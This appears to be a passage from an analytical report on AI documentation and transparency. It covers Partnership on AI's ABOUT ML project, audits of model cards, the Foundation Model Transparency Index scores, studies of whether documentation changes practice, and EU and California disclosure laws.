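Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from PAI in October 2020 after about a year as a Partner. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in PAI. Access Now had joined hoping to influence corporate behaviour, but did not find that PAI had changed member companies' attitude or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.

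Access Now also disagreed with PAI about policy. It wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, while PAI took no position on whether anyone should use facial recognition. PAI's members included companies that sold the technology and civil society groups that campaigned against it.

Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), Lyons said that corporate members were already making "incremental choices" because of their involvement. For example, Facebook and Microsoft took part in a contest to detect deepfakes. Lyons also pointed to PAI's work on fairness, accountability and transparency, the research area that included ABOUT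 ML, but declined to name the companies that had taken part.

Access Now's letter is weak evidence on ABOUT ML in particular, because it does not mention the project and Access Now left before PAI released version 1 or ran any pilots. But Lyons's reply gave outsiders no way to check whether the transparency work had changed any company's behaviour.

### The White House citation

In Tanjaya's summary of the pilots, PAI states that the White House cited the Reference Document as "an important effort to move from principles to practice". The White House did cite the document, but the quoted praise is PAI's wording.

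ABOUT ML appears in the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a set of principles for automated systems that had no legal force. The chapter on telling people when and how such systems affect them, reproduced in the White House's *Notice and Explanation*, lists real-life examples. One is a transparency framework that "a collection of non-profit organizations and companies" developed together. The main text names neither PAI nor ABOUT ML, but an endnote identifies the framework as the ABOUT ML Reference Document. The next endnote cites model cards as a similar framework.

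The Reference Document mainly advises people inside organisations, so the public learns something only if a company follows the advice and publishes the result. The White House somewhat overstated the document's role when it wrote that such frameworks "inform the public" about the use of automated tools.

PAI was also among the many organisations that White House staff met during their consultations. Gebru and Wortman Vaughan, whose early discussions had led to ABOUT ML, both spoke on one of the expert panels. The citation shows that people writing American AI policy in 2022 knew of the project, but not that companies were using it.

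## Can documentation hold AI developers to account?

Documentation could make developers more accountable in four ways, according to Amy Winecoff and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil society group that works on technology policy. People who buy or build on a system can learn from its documentation how to use it responsibly. Teams in the same company can use it to discuss risks. Writing it can make developers think about possible harms, and keeping it can support other controls, such as audits. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed formats and 22 studies of how people use them, some of which they found through ABOUT ML's references, in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*.

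The link to audits matters most to outsiders. An auditor can test a finished model for errors, but no test will show how the company chose its training data or whether anyone reviewed the ethical risks. If staff didn't write that down at the time, it may be very hard to reconstruct. Gebru and her colleagues made a similar case in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), listing accountability, less bias and better choices of dataset among the benefits.

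Documentation can also be quick to write. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) report that one of them, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, wrote detailed model cards for 42 models in about 40 minutes each. But the researcher was summarising models for outside readers. A company that has to collect facts from several teams will need longer, as PAI's pilots showed.

### Disclosure without power

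Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that people who can see inside a system do not necessarily understand or control it. Of the ten limits of transparency they describe, the most serious for ABOUT ML is that disclosure achieves little if nobody who reads it can make the developer respond. People who keep learning about problems they cannot fix may become cynical. Transparency also leaves the reader to find the information, interpret it and act on it. Ananny and Crawford would rather hold the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software to account than look for answers inside the software alone.

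The invented lender's model is wrong about one in four applicants with short credit histories. A refused applicant who reads this in the model's documentation learns that the refusal may be a mistake, but can't make the lender reconsider. A regulator might be able to order a review, and another lender could decide not to buy the model.

ABOUT ML's Reference Document cites Ananny and Crawford and accepts that transparency is not enough for accountability. The best reply is that some readers do have power, and documents can be written for them. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should begin with the decisions their readers make. Benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer choose a model, but they are unlikely to mean much to an investor or a policymaker. Wallace works for PAI, which is also one of Allison-Hope's clients.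 In 2026 PAI published draft recommendations on what companies should disclose about AI in their financial and other public reports. Investors can respond to such disclosures by moving their money, which partly answers the objection, but the loan applicant still depends on somebody else to act.

### What voluntary documents leave out

Even a powerful reader needs a reasonably complete document. In October 2022, 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face had a model card, or 43%. These models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most users could at least find a card. Liang and colleagues used keywords to check which of the usual sections each card contained:

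| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers explained how they had trained a model, but few included a section on how well it worked or where it failed. Software appears to have generated 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact. Automation could make other routine facts easier to report, but it can't easily supply a team's reasons for a particular choice.

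Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, asked 22 yes-or-no questions about 132 model documents from companies, GitHub and Hugging Face. Only four questions had an answer in more than half of the documents. Of the documents, 32% stated what people should not use the model for, 35% discussed ethics or bias, and fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem. Companies' model cards were generally fuller than those on Hugging Face.

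Later audits found similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 97 different headings for information about usage, which makes them hard to compare. *TEDI* (2025) applied 143 indicators to the documentation of more than 100 datasets that combine media such as text and images. Many of the datasets commonly used in research did not meet minimum ethical standards.

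The most detailed audit of large developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into a company's main model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 what happens afterwards. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, and the average score rose by almost ten points.

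The final average was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

(One passage in the paper gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but the figures above match the changes it reports from 2024.)

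The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline. The average for these nine companies fell only from 55 to 49, and much of the rest came from new entrants such as xAI and Midjourney, which both scored 14. The test also became harder. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. Still, some companies disclosed less than before. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

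Companies were most secretive about their training data. On average they met 15% of the indicators for its basic properties, such as size and languages. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score is due to test material that was in the training data.

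A score also depends heavily on what the researchers decide to count. xAI scored about 80% in a study by Mamirov and colleagues, but 14 in Wan and colleagues' index. Mamirov's team used language models to score whatever it could find online, and gave 45% of the marks to critical risks and safety evaluation. Wan's team gave about a third of the marks to data, computing and other inputs, which xAI barely discloses. The two teams also assessed different versions of xAI's model, Grok.

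### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Google told Wan and colleagues that details of its training data could help someone poison it by planting material that corrupts the model. It also argued that exact computing figures, combined with other facts, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its methods. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to withhold details of their data, and describing a risk may make it easier for an injured customer to sue.

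Disclosure can also expose the people whose data a company holds. Companies can reduce this risk by publishing totals and categories instead of individual records, as Anthropic did with its analysis of a million conversations.

The drawbacks of disclosure don't fully explain why developers withhold information. Eight companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft, even though security might seem a reason to keep that secret. IBM met all 34 indicators on the resources behind its model, which shows that full disclosure of those resources is possible. But IBM probably had less to lose. It put the cost of its Granite model at $10 million, and the developers of the models that outsiders believe used the most computing power reveal the least.

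*Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it. Customers seem to have some influence too. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Business customers take on some of a model's risk and may insist on knowing about it. This supports the reply to Ananny and Crawford, although four companies are a small sample and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

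PAI membership made no obvious difference to companies' scores. Among PAI's Partners, IBM scored 95, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while Microsoft and Apple declined to take part.

### Does documentation change what people do?

Winecoff and Bogen found little direct evidence that documentation leads to better governance. Only eight of the 37 formats they reviewed came with evidence from people using them. They list Raji and Yang's paper on ABOUT ML, which predates the pilots, among four papers with no evaluation.

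The most encouraging experiment is in Karen Boyd's *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). Boyd gave 23 participants a machine learning problem and a dataset with deliberate ethical flaws, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. The 11 who also received a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. But Winecoff and Bogen point out that participants without a datasheet often recognised similar problems when the researcher prompted them, and that both groups struggled to work out what to do about them.

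Boyd's participants read a datasheet that somebody else had written, and writing one may do less to make people think. For a 2022 study, Amy Heger and four colleagues, including Wallach and Wortman Vaughan, interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer questions from datasheets. The participants generally did not connect the questions with responsible AI, and they found it hard to judge what somebody unfamiliar with their data would need to know. This is a difficulty for ABOUT ML, which relies on many of the same questions to make teams reflect.

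Better prompts might help. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that displays the sections of a model card beside a data scientist's code, explains each one and warns about any that are empty. They gave 16 people a flawed model card to improve and a new model to build and document. Half of the participants had the tool, and all 16 had just heard about model cards.

Three of the eight people in the DocML group added notes on ethics, against none of the eight in the other group. That is weak evidence. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten:

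C(8,3) / C(16,3) = 56 / 560 = 0.10

Because of a technical fault, one of the three got the tool only at the end of the last task. DocML did not make the cards more accurate either. Each person had three planted errors to find. The DocML group fixed nine of its 24, and the other group fixed ten of 24.

There is even less evidence about how documentation affects readers. Liang and colleagues added their 42 new model cards in two batches and compared downloads with those of similar models. Downloads rose by 29% for the second batch of 16 models, but there was no clear effect for the first batch of 26, perhaps because of the Thanksgiving holiday. A download also doesn't show that anyone read the warnings or used the model more carefully. Winecoff and Bogen also cite a study in which many non-technical practitioners used a model's documentation to assess its risks and still misunderstood the model's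 basic purpose.

Together, these studies suggest that documentation can help people notice a problem but seldom gives them the means to fix it. Staff often lack the authority to make changes. At one organisation in Winecoff and Bogen's review, practitioners recognised that racial identity is complex, but their employer still recorded race in fixed, mutually exclusive categories. In a more hopeful case from the review, Wikipedia communities made better-informed decisions about an AI system after documenting it together. They discussed the design as they wrote, instead of receiving a finished document.

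### Who checks the documents?

Audits of model cards mostly check whether a company has disclosed something, and seldom whether the disclosure is true. Bhat and colleagues recorded only whether a topic appeared, because they could not judge the quality of the answers consistently. Winecoff and Bogen describe errors in documentation, including text that practitioners copied from a different system's documents and published documents that gave the wrong licence. Omissions are also a danger, as OCHA's moderators feared.

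Some companies invite outsiders to check their work. Salesforce reported in the model card for its CTRL language model that third parties, including PAI, had evaluated the model before release. But the company decides whether to do this, so the strongest reply to the objection is a legal duty to keep records that a regulator can inspect.

The European Union now imposes such a duty. Under Article 53 of its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. They must also give information about their models to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of many openly released models are exempt from keeping the technical documentation and from informing these companies.

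A voluntary code of practice provides a Model Documentation Form. It covers the model's design, training process, data, computing power and energy use, and marks which items are for regulators and which are for companies building on the model. Companies refused to disclose much of this information for the index. To limit the risk of exposing trade secrets, the law gives regulators more information than the public and requires officials to protect those secrets. Wan and colleagues report that seven of their 13 companies had fully signed the code by late 2025 and xAI had signed part of it. The other five had not signed, but they must still comply with the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

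The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, so they can compare the documents with the system, which readers of a voluntary model card have no power to insist on. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

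Members of the public get much less from the Act. In December 2025, before enforcement began, Wan and colleagues predicted that the required summaries of training data would raise scores in future editions of the index, but no later edition seems to be out yet.

California relies more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new model, including its intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must also publish their approach to catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.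 Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, with much of the same information as a datasheet, including the data's sources and whether it contains personal information.

These laws probably resemble ABOUT ML because they draw on the same earlier work. The preamble to the EU Act encourages developers of open-source tools to use "model cards and data sheets", but does not mention ABOUT ML. Wan and colleagues write that the Act's requirements for general-purpose models incorporated their 2023 index, and they trace their indicators to research that includes datasheets, data statements and model cards. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, also helped write the EU code.
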